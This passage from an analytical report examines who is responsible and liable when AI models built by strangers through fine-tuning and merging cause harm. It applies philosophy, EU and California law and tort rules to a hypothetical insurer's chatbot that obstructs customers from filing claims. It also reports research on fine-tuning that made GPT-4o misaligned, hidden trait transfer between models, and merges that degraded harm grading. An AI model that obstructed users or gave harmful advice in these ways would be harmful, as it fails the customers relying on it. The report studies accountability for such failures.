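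*Uncovering the gap* reduces such gaps to problems of many hands or collective agency, but both ideas fit a company better than they fit strangers who share files. In 2024, Isaac Taylor found collective responsibility of limited use because existing models of it either don't apply to AI or describe a kind of responsibility that leaves the problems the gap causes in place. The case of Ruth, Karim and Olga supports his conclusion, since they have no shared intention or organisation.

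According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, van de Poel and colleagues also consider a weaker kind of group, made up of people who have no common aim but could reasonably be expected to organize to prevent harm. Ruth and Karim had no reason to organize before the assistant obstructed anyone. If someone told all the contributors about the fault, and they could fix it only by cooperating, they might be to blame for what happened next if they refused.

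Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues, contrary to the usual diagnosis, that many people are responsible for the harm AI causes and that the difficulty is dealing with so many of them. *Diffused responsibility*, which concerns AI systems that advise doctors, connects the two positions. If responsibility is spread among many people and nobody manages this properly, each may leave the problem to the others, and a responsibility gap can follow.

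*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) shows how the order of decisions can produce either result. In the paper, someone is responsible only if they had an action guaranteed to prevent the outcome. Ann, Bob and Charles are a dance team whose rules require a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour, but they wear red, white and blue. If they dressed without consulting one another, nobody is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a match. If the men dressed first and Ann could see their choices, only she is responsible. If Ann dressed first and the men followed, both men are responsible.

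The insurer resembles Ann in the second version, since it came last and could have prevented the harm by not using the assistant. However, Jiang and Naumov assume that everyone can see all earlier choices, while the insurer saw Olga's finished model but not what went into it. Coming last is a reason for blame only to the extent that the last person could find out what the others had done or test the result.

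Jiang and Naumov's standard can also be too demanding. Suppose a prisoner will be spared execution only if both a clemency board and a governor agree, and both refuse. Neither could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, so Jiang and Naumov find a responsibility gap, whichever of the two decides first. By Braham and van Hees's test, both are responsible if they decide independently, because each could have avoided being a cause of the death by agreeing to clemency. That seems closer to how most people would judge them. The same problem might arise in AI if a developer and a deployer both skip a safety check and each points out that the other's check was also necessary.

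Sometimes people are to blame for a harm, but their combined blame seems too small for it. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) reports that some philosophers see this kind of gap in the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, where several individuals were responsible for the crash. Thompson makes the same observation about large organisations, where small mistakes can add up to enormous damage. For the insurer's assistant, a partial gap is more plausible than either a complete gap or an abundance of blame, because the insurer was careless, Olga may have been slightly careless, and Ruth and Karim have good excuses.

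Van de Poel and colleagues suggest that whether such a shortfall is morally troubling depends on why we want to assign responsibility. If we want to give wrongdoers what they deserve, we shouldn't be troubled that Ruth escapes blame, because she did nothing wrong. If we want the customer compensated or the assistant repaired, the lack of blame is troubling only when nobody else has to pay or act.

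### An impossibility theorem and its assumptions

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some systems no satisfactory division of responsibility exists. They require four things:

1. People or AI agents have a share of responsibility only if they affected the outcome.
2. Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew.
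3. Somebody has more than a trivial share.
4. All the shares add up to 1.

They then consider a feedback loop of *n* members, including at least one human and one AI agent, that all influence one another. For each AI agent, they multiply the proportion of its actions that fall outside human approval by a measure of how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. Λ is the smallest of these products. They derive that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. Only the loop's members affect those outcomes, so their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. For example, in a trading system with a three-member loop and Λ = 0.7, the shares add up to at most 0.9, so at least 10% can't be assigned to anyone.

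Ruth, Karim and Olga passed their work along in one direction, with no loop back to an earlier contributor. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that responsibility can always be fully divided in such cases. But Tibebu and Shemtaga's second and fourth requirements can conflict even without a loop or any AI. Suppose someone loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills them. The shooter could foresee a 1/6 chance of the death, so the shooter's share of responsibility can be at most 1/6. Nobody else affected the outcome, so the other 5/6 is left unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result only by assuming that the contributors' probabilities always add up to at least 1.

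The shooter is to blame for the whole death, so the second requirement must be wrong, at least as a condition of blame. A person can be entirely at fault for taking a small risk. The requirement also gives people a reason to avoid learning about a danger, because Olga could lower her maximum share by doing so. Shares of blame don't have to add up to 1 either, since each of the two snipers can be fully to blame for the same death.

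Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. This doesn't help when no group could answer for the outcome, as in Olga's case. Their theorem is more useful as a warning against promising that one named supervisor will answer for everything a highly autonomous system does, because that person may have had little chance to foresee or prevent what it did.

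### The insecure-code case

Betley and colleagues are not to blame for making GPT-4o misaligned. They had no reason to expect it, and they studied and reported the behaviour instead of giving the model to customers. OpenAI had a similar excuse at the time. Even if stories about villains in the pre-training data contributed, it isn't clear that the company had a reasonable alternative, since removing every story with a villain would also remove much of literature.

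A stranger who now fine-tunes a model on the same 6,000 examples and offers it as a general assistant would have a much weaker excuse. They would be to blame even if they didn't foresee the advice about antifreeze, because they should have known that such training can cause harmful answers to unrelated questions. If they also hid the training data, they would be more to blame, because the next person would be less likely to find the problem.

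### The owl case

Suppose that ten strangers had passed on a tendency to give dangerous medical advice instead of a harmless preference for owls. Before anyone had discovered subliminal learning, the strangers in the middle would have had an excellent excuse, because they had seen only numbers.

After the discovery, they could foresee that a model's outputs may carry a hidden trait, but not which one. It would be unreasonable to expect them to test for every possible trait. A better precaution is to choose a student with a different base model from the teacher's, which makes this kind of inheritance less likely. Someone who skipped this precaution when building a medical assistant from an unknown teacher's data might be negligent. The first stranger would be to blame in any case if they knew about the dangerous advice and published the numbers without a warning.

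### The merge case

Choudhary and colleagues did nothing wrong by making models that had lost most of their ability to grade harm, because they measured and reported the loss. If two strangers had each made one of the fine-tunes, they would also have a good excuse, because neither could have known which model someone would combine with theirs, or in what proportions.

Someone who merged the two models and released the result as a tool for grading harmful prompts would clearly be to blame if users relied on its grades. This kind of failure was foreseeable, because researchers had reported since at least 2023 that merging can damage the abilities of the original models. The person would also have known which ability to check. Running the grading fine-tuner's own test on the merged model would have taken little effort, and the drop in its score would have been obvious.

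## Assigning liability and duties when no one is to blame

Suppose the insurer had tested Olga's model carefully before using it. Its staff spent a week asking for a human in every way they could think of, and the assistant always gave them the telephone number. It obstructs only customers who have already sent more than twenty messages, and nobody thought to test a conversation that long. Perhaps no one is to blame in this case, but the customer has still lost £4,000 and the assistant still needs repair.

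*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm in AI supply chains. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. The insurer could switch the assistant off, accept the customer's late claim, and pay for any expenses the delay caused. Olga could warn other people who use her model.

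### Making everyone responsible by default

In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), Luciano Floridi considers outcomes that are good or bad even though every act leading to them was morally neutral. He proposes that everyone whose actions helped cause such an outcome should, by default, bear full responsibility for it, whatever they intended.

The proposal combines ideas from three fields. Backpropagation, a step in training neural networks, works backwards from an error in the output to the parameters that contributed to it. Strict liability is the legal rule that people may have to pay for harm even if they were not at fault. The third idea is common knowledge: if everyone in a network knows that they will all be held responsible for a bad outcome, they have a reason to check what they pass on.

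The obvious objection is that this is unfair to Ruth, who made a patient tutor and could not have foreseen the rest. Floridi can reply that the point is to improve the network, not to punish anyone in it. That is a good reply for people who work together and can change how they do so, but Ruth has never heard of Karim, and it is unclear what she should do differently next time. The comparison with backpropagation is also imperfect, because backpropagation computes a separate correction for each parameter, while Floridi's default assigns full responsibility to everyone. The proposal therefore supports a modest duty, such as responding to fault reports, better than it supports making Ruth pay £4,000.

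### Strict liability

Economists have a different argument for liability without fault. Suppose the week of testing leaves a 0.5% chance that ten customers will lose £4,000 each, an expected loss of £200. Another week would cost £3,000, so the insurer isn't negligent under Learned Hand's test if it stops there. The customers would bear the £200 under a negligence rule, whereas strict liability would shift it to the insurer.

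The insurer would do the same amount of testing under either rule. But if the assistant saves only £150, strict liability gives the insurer a reason to answer the telephone instead of using the assistant. Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that a negligence rule affects how carefully people do something, while strict liability also affects how much of it they do.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) treats strict liability for those who deploy AI agents as an open legal question. It warns that the scale of the risk will keep deployers from using agents at all if they can't manage or insure it. One reply is that some deterrence is desirable, since an assistant that can't cover the damage it does may not be worth having. But the objection has some force for people who can't estimate the damage. Strict liability suits the insurer much better than Olga, because the insurer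 knows how many customers it has and how large their claims are, while Olga doesn't know who uses her model or for what.

Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties every AI agent to an identifiable legal person. The register would help a customer find someone to sue, but it wouldn't show how likely a fault is.

The insurer should also pay for a simpler reason. If the customer's claim was valid, the insurer would have owed the £4,000, and it kept the money only because its own assistant made the customer miss a deadline.

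### The social connection model

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wanted to explain what people in rich countries owe to workers in sweatshops. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) describes three excuses that Young thought the ordinary model of liability leaves open. People can say they didn't know enough, were working for somebody else, or had no power over the result.

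Young's social connection model adds a second kind of responsibility. Everyone who takes part in or benefits from the processes that produce an injustice shares a duty to help change those processes. How much a person must do depends on their position and power. Victims share the duty too, because they know the problem well and have the strongest motive to solve it.

Buddeberg applies this to the people who label data for AI systems. Many of them are in East Africa and South-East Asia, and they often have short contracts, long hours and very low pay. AI companies and their users benefit from this work, though few users know about it. Buddeberg also draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people are jointly responsible for finding problems and making sure somebody is assigned to solve them. Apel's idea is relevant to models built by strangers because often nobody has been assigned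 to solve the problems.

Buddeberg objects that shared responsibility may achieve little against AI companies, which are powerful enough to shape the public debate that is supposed to restrain them. The reply is that the duty to resist injustice doesn't depend on the chance of success, and that collective action can at least keep an injustice from growing. Martha Nussbaum's worry about Young's model was that if we only look forward, people who neglect their duty are never to blame. One can answer that neglecting a shared duty is itself a fault, but when thousands of people share the duty, it is hard to say when any one of them has neglected it.

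One faulty chatbot is hardly a structural injustice. But if most insurers used assistants like this one, customers with time and good English would eventually get through, while the others would lose money. Ruth and Karim might then share a duty to press for better information on model pages, even though neither owed the customer anything.

### Taking responsibility voluntarily

Someone can also volunteer to take responsibility. In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon did. In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener rejected this and argued that people can instead make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system causes, even after it has happened, much as they can give consent by saying so.

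One objection is that nobody can become responsible for something just by announcing it. This is strong against volunteering for blame, since a blameless commander who accepts punishment is only a scapegoat. It is weaker against Kiener's version, because if Olga writes to the customer, explains how she made the model and promises to look for the fault, the customer can now fairly expect her to look for it.

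However, the people who would lose the most by accepting responsibility have the least reason to volunteer for it. An insurer could also accept responsibility in a press release and still refuse to pay a claim. Voluntary responsibility is therefore useful alongside legal duties but a poor substitute for them.

### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act places the main duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", who must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale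 risk specific to the most capable models). The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP).

For many large language models, training compute is about 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose Ruth and Karim both started from a model with 8 billion parameters that its developer had trained on 15 trillion tokens:

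| Step | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original training on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Threshold for a modifier | 2.4 × 10²³ | 33.3% |
| Ruth's fine-tuning on 50 million tokens | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0003% |
| Karim's fine-tuning on 20 million tokens | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0001% |

Ruth would need 100,000 times as much data, or 5 trillion tokens, to reach the threshold. If she couldn't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, a fixed threshold would apply. For most models it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 700 billion tokens in her case. For models with systemic risk it is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

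The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold. Even modifiers who exceed it have to document only their own changes and new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

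The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus. None of the amendments listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects the one-third test. (The law firm gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the Commission's own page dates them 18 July 2025.)

Compute doesn't matter if the modification produces a high-risk AI system, such as one for selecting job applicants. The modifier may then become the system's provider, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. The Digital Omnibus postponed most of the rules for such uses to 2 December 2027. These rules would probably not cover the insurer's assistant, since the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not water damage claims.

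### Whether a merge can cross the line

When Olga averaged the two models, her computer did one addition and one division for each of 8 billion parameters, or 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations in total. None of these operations was training, and the threshold is about 15 trillion times higher. If only her own compute counts, no merge of this kind will ever reach it.

One could instead count the compute used to train the models she merged. The European Commission (2025) says that when someone combines models' weights, the compute used to train those weights counts toward the merged model's *cumulative* training compute. But the Act uses that figure to decide whether a model has systemic risk, which it presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. A merged model could exceed that threshold. If a base model used 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and two fine-tunes used 0.3 × 10²⁴ each, the merged model's total would be 1.02 × 10²⁵, counting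 the base once.

The guidelines don't clearly extend this rule to the one-third test. If they did, Ruth's and Karim's combined compute would still be almost nothing. But if two companies had each trained the 8-billion-parameter model on another 3 trillion tokens, each would have used 20% of the original compute and stayed below the threshold. Merging their models would bring the total to 40%, so the person who merged them could become a provider even though neither company was one.

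Olga could still count as a provider if compute is only an indication. The guidelines' underlying test is whether a change significantly increases a model's risk, and a merge that removed the model's refusals could do that. However, the *General FAQ* is stricter and describes modifiers as providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third compute threshold. Olga could also point out that the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. In practice, she almost certainly has no duties as a provider.

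The threshold measures how much compute a modification used, which the experiments in this report show is a poor predictor of the modification's effect. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and calls it mainly forward-looking. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a compute threshold with a check for new or increased risks, which would be more likely to catch a dangerous merge than a compute threshold alone.

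### The revised Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it doesn't compensate anyone. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, requires manufacturers to pay for certain kinds of harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault. It covers software, including AI systems. (Buddeberg also mentions a separate directive on AI liability as if it had become law, but the Commission only proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.)

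The directive affects contributors differently:

- **Component makers** are liable if their component was defective and made the whole product defective. They can escape liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the product into which someone else built the component.
- **Substantial modifiers** count as manufacturers if they change a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. They aren't liable for defects in parts that they didn't affect.
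- **Makers of free and open-source software** are exempt if they develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for its defects.

The second rule could cover a merge, since a hazard doesn't require any particular amount of compute. However, Hacker and Holweg want someone to count as a new manufacturer under this rule if and only if they become a new provider under the AI Act. This would make the law more consistent, but combined with the Commission's one-third test, it would also exempt nearly everyone who fine-tunes or merges models from liability as a manufacturer. Their proposal therefore depends on their additional check for risks.

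If Ruth, Karim and Olga gave their models away as a hobby, they would probably be exempt. The company behind the base model is a harder case, because it may publish its weights for free to attract customers for its paid services. Some open-weight models also have licences that restrict their use, so they may not count as free software.

The insurer is the easiest to classify, because it built the assistant for use in its business. But even if it were in the EU, the directive wouldn't help the customer recover the missed £4,000 insurance payment, because it covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. The customer would have to rely on the insurance contract or on other law. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

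### How California counts fine-tuning

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer later applies. If a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the first run and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered.

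This seems to count a developer's own work but not the work of strangers. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. If Ruth fine-tuned another company's frontier model on her tutoring transcripts, she would add only a tiny amount of compute to that company's total, so on the most natural reading she would not become a frontier developer.

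An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered some people with no connection to a model's original developer. It included models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A hobbyist's merge would not have come close to those thresholds either.

### Dividing the bill

When several parties are liable for the same harm, the law also needs a rule for what happens if one of them can't pay. Suppose a court did hold the insurer, Olga and Karim liable, and assigned them 60%, 30% and 10% of the £4,000, but Olga has no money.

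| Rule | Insurer pays | Karim pays | Olga pays | Customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | £2,400 | £400 | £0 | £2,800 |
| Joint and several liability | £3,600 | £400 | £0 | £4,000 |
| The same, with Olga's share reallocated | £3,429 | £571 | £0 | £4,000 |

Under several liability, each person owes only their own share. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the whole amount from any of them. In the second row, the customer collects it from the insurer, which then recovers £400 from Karim. Some American states instead divide a missing share among the others in proportion to their own shares, as in the last row. When more than one business is liable, the Product Liability Directive makes them jointly and severally liable.

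The usual complaint about joint liability is that a rich defendant with a small share may end up paying for everyone. The customer could have demanded all £4,000 from Karim, who would then have had to pursue the insurer. Defenders reply that someone has to bear the risk that Olga can't pay, and that it should be someone liable rather than the victim. This reply assumes that a court has already found grounds for holding each person liable. Joint liability can't make Ruth pay if there were no such grounds in her case.

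The best-known case of market-share liability began when Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it hadn't made the pills.

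For example, if the damages are $1 million and the three companies in court had 50%, 30% and 10% of the market, they owe $500,000, $300,000 and $100,000. The same court decided in 1988 that each company owes only its own share, so the victim does not recover the remaining $100,000. A company may pay in a case where its pills harmed no one, but over many similar cases it should pay for roughly the harm it caused.

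This reasoning works because the companies' pills were interchangeable. Models usually aren't, and a popular one may be much safer than an obscure one, so downloads would be a poor measure of risk. Olga's merge also raises a different problem, since Ruth and Karim are both known to have contributed. Market shares would make more sense if several companies sold copies of the same faulty adapter and the insurer couldn't tell which company had sold it its copy.

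### Where to place the duties

Preventing future failures is a separate problem from compensating people for past ones. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) compare three approaches: regulating those who modify models, making base developers reduce the risks of modification, and relying on voluntary guidance and clearer civil liability rules. They expect duties on base developers to be necessary, and would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

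Base developers are few and usually well funded, but they can't predict everything that strangers will do with their models. If they were held responsible for all of it, they might forbid harmless modifications or stop publishing weights. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma note in *Untangling AI Openness* that SB 1047 would have imposed duties after release that developers of open-weight models couldn't fulfil, because they can't update copies that people have already downloaded. A more reasonable rule would require developers to test how their models respond to common kinds of fine-tuning, publish the results and pass on warnings.

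Modifiers know what they changed, but there are many of them, and they often know little about the model they started with. Broad duties would be hardest on small developers and might lead them to share models privately, where nobody can inspect them. Hacker and Holweg suggest that the base developer test the original model in general conditions and the modifier test the new version in its intended setting. If the original behaves well and the modified version doesn't, they think it reasonable to attribute the fault to the modification.

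This rule is sensible for deciding who should make repairs but less reliable for deciding what caused the fault, because a base model can pass every test and still contain the character that somebody else's fine-tuning brings out. In a merge, both original versions may also behave well separately, and the rule then points to Olga, the only person who could have tested them together.

Model hubs have received less attention. Under the Commission's guidelines, when a person uploads a model to someone else's repository, the uploader, not the host, is the provider. But a hub could require uploaders to name the parent models, and could notify everyone downstream when someone reports a fault. Both measures would cost little per model, and naming the parents would also slow the loss of licence records. Making hubs liable for harm would be riskier, since their safest response would be to delete any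 unusual model.

That leaves the deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, whose research Microsoft funded, would keep the business that uses an AI system primarily responsible, but would also give its suppliers duties according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria often point to different people:

| Party | What it can do at reasonable cost | Likely effect of making it pay for everything |
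|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Test typical modifications and publish warnings | Fewer open models |
| Ruth and Karim | Describe their training data and intended uses | Less sharing by hobbyists |
| Olga | Test the merge and list its parents | Anonymous uploads |
| Hub | Record parents and pass on fault reports | Removal of harmless models |
| Insurer | Test with its own customers' questions, monitor complaints and provide a way around the assistant | Higher prices or less use of AI |

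The effect in the last row is the easiest to accept, because the insurer gets the savings from the assistant and can compare them with the cost. If it has to pay, it also has a reason to choose models with good documentation, which would reward contributors like Ruth for providing it. Documentation can't tell a deployer everything about a model, but the deployer can limit the damage from what it doesn't know. For example, the insurer could have extended the deadline for anyone who had tried to report a claim through the assistant.

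### The insecure-code case

Betley and colleagues harmed no one, so they owe no compensation. If a company had fine-tuned a model on the same data before anyone knew of the effect, and its customers had followed the model's dangerous advice, the company would have been the right party to compensate them because it chose the data and sold the product.

Under the AI Act guidelines, the organization that modified the model would not be a provider, because the modification was too small. Even at 1,000 tokens per example, the 6,000 examples total 6 million tokens, while a modern base model is trained on trillions. Under the Product Liability Directive, the organization could still count as a manufacturer, because the modification created a new hazard. Unless a member state has excluded it, the directive allows a defence for defects that no one could have discovered with the scientific knowledge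 of the time. That defence would be weak here, since the researchers discovered the misalignment by asking the model ordinary questions.

Who can stop the harm depends on the base model. OpenAI can switch off a fine-tuned GPT-4o because it runs on OpenAI's computers. Alibaba can't switch off copies of Qwen2.5-Coder on other people's machines, so it could only publish a warning.

### The owl case

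If ten strangers had unknowingly passed on a tendency to give dangerous medical advice, rather than a harmless preference for owls, Floridi's default would make all ten responsible. It would be fairer to make the business that offers the tenth model to patients pay for any resulting injuries, because the others couldn't have set aside money for harm from a trait they didn't know about.

That business might want to recover the cost from whoever supplied its training data. This would be difficult under the Product Liability Directive, because its recitals exclude mere information from the definition of a product, and it is uncertain whether lists of numbers used to train a model count as a component of that model. The AI Act guidelines wouldn't cover the earlier contributors either, because each student needed very little training and the compute used to train a teacher doesn't count towards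 its student's total.

Everyone in the chain could still have a duty to act once someone discovered the trait. Each would need to tell the next person which teacher had produced the data, because no one else would know. The last developer could then train a replacement without that data.

### The merge case

The Product Liability Directive would probably not apply to a hobbyist who merged the two models and gave the result away, even if they had been careless. A company that built the merged model into a paid service for screening medical questions would be liable if the missing grades led to an injury. The two fine-tuners, even if they had sold their models, could argue that each model worked and that someone else caused the defect by the way they combined them.

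The person who merged the models should still withdraw the merged model or correct its description, because they can do so in minutes and only they and the hub can edit the page. The person who fine-tuned the grading model has no duty to repair a stranger's merge, but could help prevent the next failure by publishing the grading test alongside their model.
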